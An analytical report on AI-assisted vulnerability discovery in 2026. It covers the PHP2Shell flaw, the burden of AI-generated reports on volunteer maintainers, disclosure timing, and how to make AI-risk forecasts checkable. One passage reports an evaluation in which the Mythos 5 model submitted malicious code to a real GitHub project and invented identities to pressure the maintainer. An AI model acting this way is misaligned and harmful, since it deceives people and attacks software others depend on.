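Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, and eventually millions. About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The main known campaign took control of 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP, according to Hacktron. Two of the firewalls belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Wiz had seen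 no complete, successful attacks in its own data.

The millions of attempts show that attackers reacted within minutes and on a large scale. They do not show how many attackers there were, since one person's script can send a huge number of requests. They also do not show how many sites were close to being breached, since an exploit built for one server rarely works on another because it depends on the exact version and set-up of PHP.

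The number of confirmed break-ins is a better measure of harm, but it is a minimum, because some victims have not noticed yet. It is also low partly because the alarm led owners to take sites down, install the fix or add protective filters, and nobody knows how many break-ins this prevented. The small number therefore does not prove that the alarm was excessive, although some experts came to think it was.

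It makes more sense to judge the alarm by what people knew on 21 October. If closing a site for a day costs $20,000 and a break-in would cost $2 million, closing it is worthwhile when the chance of a break-in that day is above 1 per cent. No administrator could have ruled out a chance that high for a server holding sensitive records while exploits were circulating and there was no fix. For a small site with little to steal, the advice was probably too strict. The urgent warning was justified, but the later evidence does not support descriptions of PHP2Shell as a mass break-in.

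Many systems also remained unpatched after the warning. Wiz saw the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fall by about 67 per cent in a week, but nearly half of affected organisations still had at least one. *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (Cybernews, 2026) reports that the scanning company Censys counted more than half of 50 million exposed servers as unpatched in mid-November. Wiz and Censys observe different sets of machines, and outside scans can overcount or undercount unpatched machines, partly because some suppliers add a fix without changing the version number. Many sites also ran versions that no longer receive regular updates, though the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026) lists basic fixes for some of these.

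### What a company owes to maintainers

Much of the web depends on PHP, but the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Since July, the Foundation has published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every CVE. The Foundation uses AI to help check and group reports, but it says a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

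The Center for AI Safety reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in a single update in October, many of them apparently found with Claude's help. Handling a given number of reports is much harder for a volunteer project than for Microsoft.

Suppose a small project can check ten reports a week and an AI company sends it 30 a week. After ten weeks, 200 reports are waiting, and if the maintainers read them in order, a new report will wait 20 weeks. One of the waiting reports may describe a flaw that attackers are already using. If the company had removed false alarms and duplicates before sending the reports, leaving eight a week, no backlog would have built up.

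The company should therefore send maintainers verified reports, the most serious first. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* concedes that leading models produce many false positives. In that programme, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reproduce each finding, remove duplicates, reassess its severity and propose a patch in the form the maintainers prefer. The maintainers decide which patches to use and how to disclose the flaws. This is a good standard for other companies. A proposed patch helps, but maintainers still need time to review it, especially when a mistake could break other people's software.

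Verification also helps protect maintainers from potentially harmful demonstration code. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns them never to run a reporter's code directly on their own machines. A company that has already reproduced the flaw can supply evidence that is safer to check.

Sustained funding also helps. In May, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a security team funded by a grant from Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project. By September, AI tools had brought so many reports and proposed changes that the Foundation hired another developer, but only for a short term (PHP Foundation, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, 2026). Many of the reports described ordinary bugs, which were worth fixing but took time. After the October release, the Foundation asked companies and governments that depend on PHP for sustained funding.

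Sundararajan objects that AI companies can profit by selling tools that make attacks easier and then selling protection. Paying maintainers for their time would not remove that conflict of interest, but it would mean that volunteers were not working unpaid to deal with a discovery that the company uses in its marketing.

The hardest obligation to settle is how quickly a company should report the flaws its model finds. Reporting them slowly leaves known flaws unfixed for longer, but reporting them all at once may delay the repair of the worst. The company should ask maintainers how many reports they can handle and hold back reports of minor flaws. It should immediately report any flaw it believes attackers already know about, whatever the agreed pace.

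### Warning early or staying silent

The best argument for staying silent is that a warning without a fix may help attackers more than users. For PHP2Shell, the project said that only an update was a complete solution, so an early warning could have left most owners with few options beyond partial protection or going offline. Protective filters can also reveal a flaw. Fastly, a competitor of Cloudflare, notes that attackers can test which requests a new filter blocks and work out what it is meant to stop.

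Supporters of early warning answer that attackers may already know about a flaw. The first attempt Amazon saw to exploit the flaws came four days before the fixes were released, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. A long embargo also gives attackers more time to find a flaw themselves. If they have a 3 per cent chance of finding it each week, the chance over a ten-week embargo is about 26 per cent. Organisations left out of the embargo do not know they are exposed, so they cannot prepare as those inside it can.

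An advance notice can partly address both concerns. The PHP team's notice of 20 October gave the severity and the release time but did not describe the flaws. Administrators could use the hours before the release to list their servers, find out who was responsible for updating them and arrange a maintenance window. The team had little choice by then, but a planned notice a day or two ahead would be sensible for any flaw this serious.

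A fuller warning before the fix makes sense if users can protect themselves without the fix. On 23 October, PHP's developers publicly described a related flaw, named a setting that would block it, and left the fix for the regular release on 19 November. Few sites had the configuration the attack required, and those that did could change the setting immediately. PHP2Shell affected far more sites, and users could not fully protect themselves before the fix.

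Millions of servers may never get the fix, so a company can't realistically stay silent until everyone has installed it. Once the fix is public, skilled attackers can study it, and defenders need enough information to check whether someone has already broken in, but they don't need a video of the exploit working. The company should therefore publish its advice to defenders with the fix, and wait to demonstrate what its model can do until most users have had time to update.

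## Checking earlier warnings and reassurances against events

A company can settle a dispute about secret flaws by publishing them once users have the fixes. A forecast of harm is harder to settle because people must first agree on what would make it correct. Much of the argument about Mythos in 2026 went on for months without that agreement.

### What makes a warning checkable

A checkable warning includes something to count, a date to count it by, a probability, and the conditions under which the warning applies. For an AI model, the main conditions are whether the developer releases it openly or restricts access, and whether its safeguards are on.

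On 7 April Anthropic predicted that it would "not be long" before abilities like those of Mythos spread, perhaps to people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the fallout "could be severe". Anthropic gave no date, measure or probability, and left it unclear what would count as the abilities spreading. In October, a reader could therefore have called the warning right because break-ins had risen, or wrong because the power was still on.

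An invented alternative might read: "If an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview on ExploitBench before October, there is a 60 per cent chance that ten named response firms will together handle at least 50 per cent more intrusions in the next three months than in the same period a year earlier. If none does, the chance is 15 per cent." Judging by the October figures, the result might have been close, but people could have checked it by counting the intrusions those firms handled.

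FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, publishes forecasts of this kind for the number of new CVEs. By mid-2026 the number was running 46 per cent above its February forecast, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, and FIRST raised its projection for the year to about 66,000. It attributed the excess partly to AI-assisted discovery, but also to a surge in advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub and to a company that was assigning CVE numbers to a backlog of older flaws. The forecast was far too low, but it was specific enough for people to measure the error and look for its causes.

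### The warnings of April

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said on 10 April that "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. A day earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos" if attackers had it, because they would gain zero-days in nearly all software. Lambert quotes both and considers Mowshowitz's claim more reasonable.

Both forecasts depend on attackers having the model, and there is no public evidence that they ever had it on any scale. Neither forecast has therefore really been tested.

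Wiblin had also called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", a claim he later withdrew. *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* explains his reasoning. Mythos seemed to find serious zero-days in every major browser and operating system Anthropic tried. The best state hackers can do that too, and with effort they can get into almost any ordinary device, so he inferred that Mythos, with some human help, probably could as well.

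He then explained where this went wrong. Only the best state-level attackers have shown they can break into iPhones remotely. Anthropic had not published enough to confirm that Mythos could take over fully updated Windows, Mac and Linux machines, and a model may find major flaws without being able to combine enough of them to break in. Later evidence supports the correction. Irregular found that even Astra did not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

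Wiblin still thought that AI required a major response in cybersecurity. He described himself as "50/50" on whether Mythos's abilities had been overstated, but nobody can score that probability because he did not say what would count as overstated.

### The reassurances of May and October

On 20 May, Vicens reported for Reuters that early fears looked overstated. Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He called Mythos a real technical advance, but thought the official response went beyond what anyone knew about how its abilities would transfer to real attacks. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, said that most threats still did not rely on AI and that ransomware attacks already took less than an hour.

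The two groups' assessments may have differed partly because they were considering different questions. The practitioners were asking whether access to such a model would immediately let attackers do something new, while officials also had to think about what would happen once such models spread. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected the remaining obstacles, computing power and the software around the model, to be "solved pretty quickly". The practitioners' reassurance was therefore likely to become outdated soon, but the headline included no time limit. Criminals also had no general access to Mythos in those six weeks, so both groups should have expected a quiet spring.

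The practitioners' narrower claims have held up well. In November the NCSC had still seen no AI use that enabled a new class of attack. The PHP fix took ten weeks, which supports their view that repairing flaws is harder than finding them. The PHP case also supports their claim that Mythos was not the only model good at finding flaws. thezvi quotes Dan Lorenc of Chainguard as saying that his company rediscovered the problem in one night with a leading model and the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP". Lorenc already knew there was something to find in PHP, which made the search much easier. But anyone who took the May headline to mean that little would change was wrong within five months.

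David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote of Anthropic's warning, "If Mythos-related threats don't materialize, the company will have a serious credibility problem," as quoted by Tangermann in *Top Security Experts Alarmed by Power of Anthropic’s New Hacker AI*. Anthropic and its critics could both claim that events proved them right, because Sacks gave no date and "Mythos-related" could mean several things. If it means criminals attacking with Mythos itself, none of the best-known cases of the autumn clearly qualifies. If it includes attacks with equally capable models, the answer is unclear, because investigators often cannot tell which model was used. If it includes what Mythos does by itself, the threat appeared in July. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that during an AISI test Mythos 5 submitted malicious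 code to a real GitHub project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but that the attack failed.

According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, Nathan Lambert said on 6 October that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He had been more cautious in his spring essay for Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, because the danger to digital infrastructure seemed more tangible to him than earlier worries about open models. In October he expected more incidents from such a release, but an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. He also said his opponents were in effect making a falsifiable prediction that open models would do unprecedented harm by crippling infrastructure.

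On 30 October Lambert wrote that he should have been more specific about what "fine" meant. He largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it". He distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down. That distinction could be used to test his view, which by that standard still held at the start of November. On 29 October, the day of the Binance theft, thezvi judged in *AI #192* that there had been no major damage because security testers and well-meaning hackers had carried out most of the important hacks, but expected this luck to run out. On 1 November, Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe* still found that no hack had brought down "a cornerstone institution".

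This still does not show what an open release of Mythos in April would have done. Lambert treated GLM-5.3 as the test, but its weights came out after Glasswing's partners had spent months finding and fixing flaws. Criminals who downloaded Mythos in April could have targeted software in which many more of those flaws were unfixed. The months after GLM-5.3's release are therefore too easy a test of his claim.

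| Claim | Verdict after the autumn | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fallout "could be severe" (Anthropic, April) | Cannot be scored | No measure, date or probability |
| Disaster if criminals or hostile states get Mythos (Wiblin, April) | Untested | No known case of their using it widely |
| Mythos can break into almost any computer (Wiblin, April) | Weakened, and withdrawn | A later model failed on fully hardened targets |
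| Such a model will not immediately make new kinds of hacking possible (practitioners, May) | Supported | The NCSC saw faster attacks of familiar kinds |
| With wide access, makers must patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks (Epoch AI, June) | Partly supported | An open model built attacks from new Firefox fixes, but many of the autumn's attackers used weak settings and exposed passwords |
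| Little has changed since GLM-5.3's release (Lambert, 6 October) | Weakened | The NCSC later reported a marked rise since September |
| An open-weight Mythos in April would have been fine (Lambert, 6 October) | Untested | Nobody released one |

New warnings appeared in October, and most of them will be just as hard to check. UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026) relays several from The Guardian. Sam Altman no longer thought "we will be able to fix all the bugs", though nobody has ever done that. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, said there would not be enough time to patch critical infrastructure. Unlike them, Cloudflare's Matthew Prince gave a period, the next two years, but he gave no measure for checking his warning.

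According to thezvi, many people at a small conference in October predicted that the internet would become "a severely hostile place" within 6 to 12 months, or between April and October 2027. Some feared that people would have to assume an attacker controlled any phone connected to the internet. Researchers could check that fear by inspecting a random sample of phones in October 2027, if they agreed now on how to choose the phones and what share of compromised phones would confirm the fear.

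### When a warning prevents the harm

A warning that persuades people to protect themselves can prevent the harm it predicted and then look like a false alarm. But someone whose warning was mistaken can also claim that it prevented the harm. To avoid this, the forecaster should state beforehand what people should observe if prevention works.

Protection rarely reaches everyone, so the most useful evidence comes from those who did not get it. In an invented example, a company warns that attackers will use a flaw to break into 100 of the 1,000 firms that run a certain program, and 800 firms install the fix in time. If the warning was right and the fix works, attackers should break into about 20 of the other 200. If they break into only one, either the warning was exaggerated or something else protected those firms. Both totals are far below 100, so the total alone cannot show whether the warning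 was right.

PHP2Shell is a real case where this comparison is informative. Few break-ins are known, but if patching alone had limited the damage, many of the servers still unpatched in mid-November should have been broken into. Unless many victims have yet to notice, something else must have protected most of those servers, such as filters or the difficulty of adapting the exploit.

Wiblin suggested four possible explanations for the quiet spring: safeguards were working, most breaches were still hidden, attackers were slow to change their habits, or Mythos really was far ahead of everything else. Each implies something that people could have looked for later.

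| Explanation for the quiet spring | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|
| Safeguards were working | Developers' records show blocked attempts, and attackers move to open models |
| Breaches were hidden | Investigators later date intrusions to the spring |
| Attackers were slow to adopt AI | Attacks rise even without a new model |
| Mythos was far ahead | Attacks rise soon after attackers can download an equivalent |

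The NCSC dates the rise to September, soon after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which fits the last explanation. But many of the attackers used cheap open models with agent frameworks to exploit old weaknesses, so slow adoption explains the rise at least as well. We could have learned more from the autumn's events if someone had recorded in May how large a rise to expect under each explanation, and when.

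Another response is to wait for harm before acting. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that this would be foolish with a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it was ready, but not with criminals who use open models. Their victims would lose billions of dollars, but everyone would see it happening. Waiting is reasonable if the damage builds up gradually, but much less so for a worm that could do most of its damage within days. It also means that the open weights can't be recalled by the time people see the harm.

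### Scoring forecasts

A probability forecast can be scored by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one analyst gave a surge in break-ins a 20 per cent chance and another gave it 70 per cent. If the surge occurs, the first analyst scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, so the second did better. If there is no surge, the scores are 0.04 and 0.49, and the first did better.

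One event cannot show who is the better forecaster. Suppose the first analyst was exactly right, and such surges follow one release in five. The second analyst would still have the better forecast one time in five by luck. After ten independent cases with the same forecasts, the second analyst would be ahead only about 3 per cent of the time. But if the second analyst had said 30 per cent instead of 70, that figure would be about a third. Forecasts about the same autumn are also not independent of one another, because a single wave of attacks can make most of them right or wrong together.

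If a forecast's condition is never met, the forecast should be marked void rather than right or wrong. A company could use this rule to avoid being scored, by forecasting only what would happen if it released a model that it intends to restrict. It should therefore also forecast what will happen under the restriction it has chosen.

### False alarms and trust

Sacks assumed that Anthropic would lose its credibility if it raised a false alarm. Research on tornado warnings provides some evidence for such an effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings not followed by a tornado). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that otherwise similar tornadoes would cause 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per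 cent more injuries.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but they then miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have made this trade by raising their threshold for a warning. Simmons saw merit in reducing false alarms, but his study with Sutter had found that neither accepting more missed storms to get fewer false alarms nor doing the reverse clearly saved more lives.

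In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found no such effect. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents took protective action. Residents' beliefs about the ratio did not match the real one, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. According to the abstract, the evidence came from four surveys with 4,162 responses, and 75 per cent of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Survey answers may not match behaviour, but areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways that Simmons and Sutter's analysis missed. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

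An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from such differences. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. The analysis covered 354 students, who each made 60 decisions. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worth the money whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the design in detail.

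Most participants received computer advice to salt when the chance of frost reached a threshold, which was 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent depending on their group. The false-alarm rate fell from 68 per cent at the lowest threshold to 53 per cent at the highest. Half of the advised participants also saw the probability of frost.

Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent reduced false alarms slightly but made no significant difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Showing the probability helped more. With advice at the 20 per cent threshold, it cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 to $991 a night, compared with a best possible result of $920. Participants also followed the advice more often. The experiments in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* also support showing probabilities. Unequivocal advice was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities, and combining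 the two captured most of the benefits of each.

These effects are probably not the same size for warnings about AI models. Someone salting roads finds out the next morning whether the warning was right, and can learn from dozens of warnings. A security team sees far fewer warnings about new models, from companies with different records, and may never find out whether one was false. The students also had only a few dollars at stake.

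The benefit of giving a probability is more likely to transfer to security warnings, because their readers also have different costs and should therefore act at different probabilities. The instruction "patch now" does not help them decide when to act.

### GPT-2

The best-known earlier dispute about an AI warning was about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it first released only a small version and promised to discuss the policy publicly after six months. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, two Brown University graduates had published a replica.

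The lack of known misuse before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model was weak evidence about the risk of misuse, because few people had the model. The lack of any well-known wave of misuse after the release was better evidence, because anyone could then download it. In hindsight, the fears about GPT-2 itself seem excessive, although people later used stronger models for much of what OpenAI had feared.

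Critics of later warnings can fairly cite GPT-2 when they ask for evidence, but it is a poor reason to dismiss a warning about Mythos. Testers had watched Mythos build working exploits, whereas GPT-2 wrote passable paragraphs. OpenAI's release process for GPT-2 is a better precedent than its warning, because it released the model in steps and set a date for explaining its decisions.

### Correcting the record

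A company that issues warnings or reassurances should keep a public, dated log of them. Each entry should contain the exact words, the evidence at the time, the condition to check and the date to check it. The company can add to old entries but should never delete or rewrite them. The log should include correct claims too, since a list of only errors would make even a careful forecaster look unreliable.

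Each claim also needs a named owner, preferably outside marketing, with the authority to publish a correction without waiting for a product launch or press inquiry. The company should decide in advance which events require the owner to review the claim.

| Trigger | What the owner does |
|---|---|
| Someone finds a factual error | Corrects it within a day and states how far off it was |
| An outside test gives a different result | Publishes both results with their test conditions |
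| The condition is met, for example because an equivalent open model appears | Starts the count and publishes a new probability |
| The date passes | Scores the forecast, or marks it as void and explains why |
| A press report drops a condition and changes the meaning | Asks for a correction and restates the claim in full |

Anthropic met the first standard when it corrected the request rate in its GTG-1002 account a day after publication. Corrections of judgement are rarer, and Wiblin's is a good model. He quoted his original sentence, gave the reasoning behind it, showed which steps had failed, and said what he still believed. The owner of a claim should send such a correction to everyone who received the original, because a security team that has already changed its plans may never look at the log.
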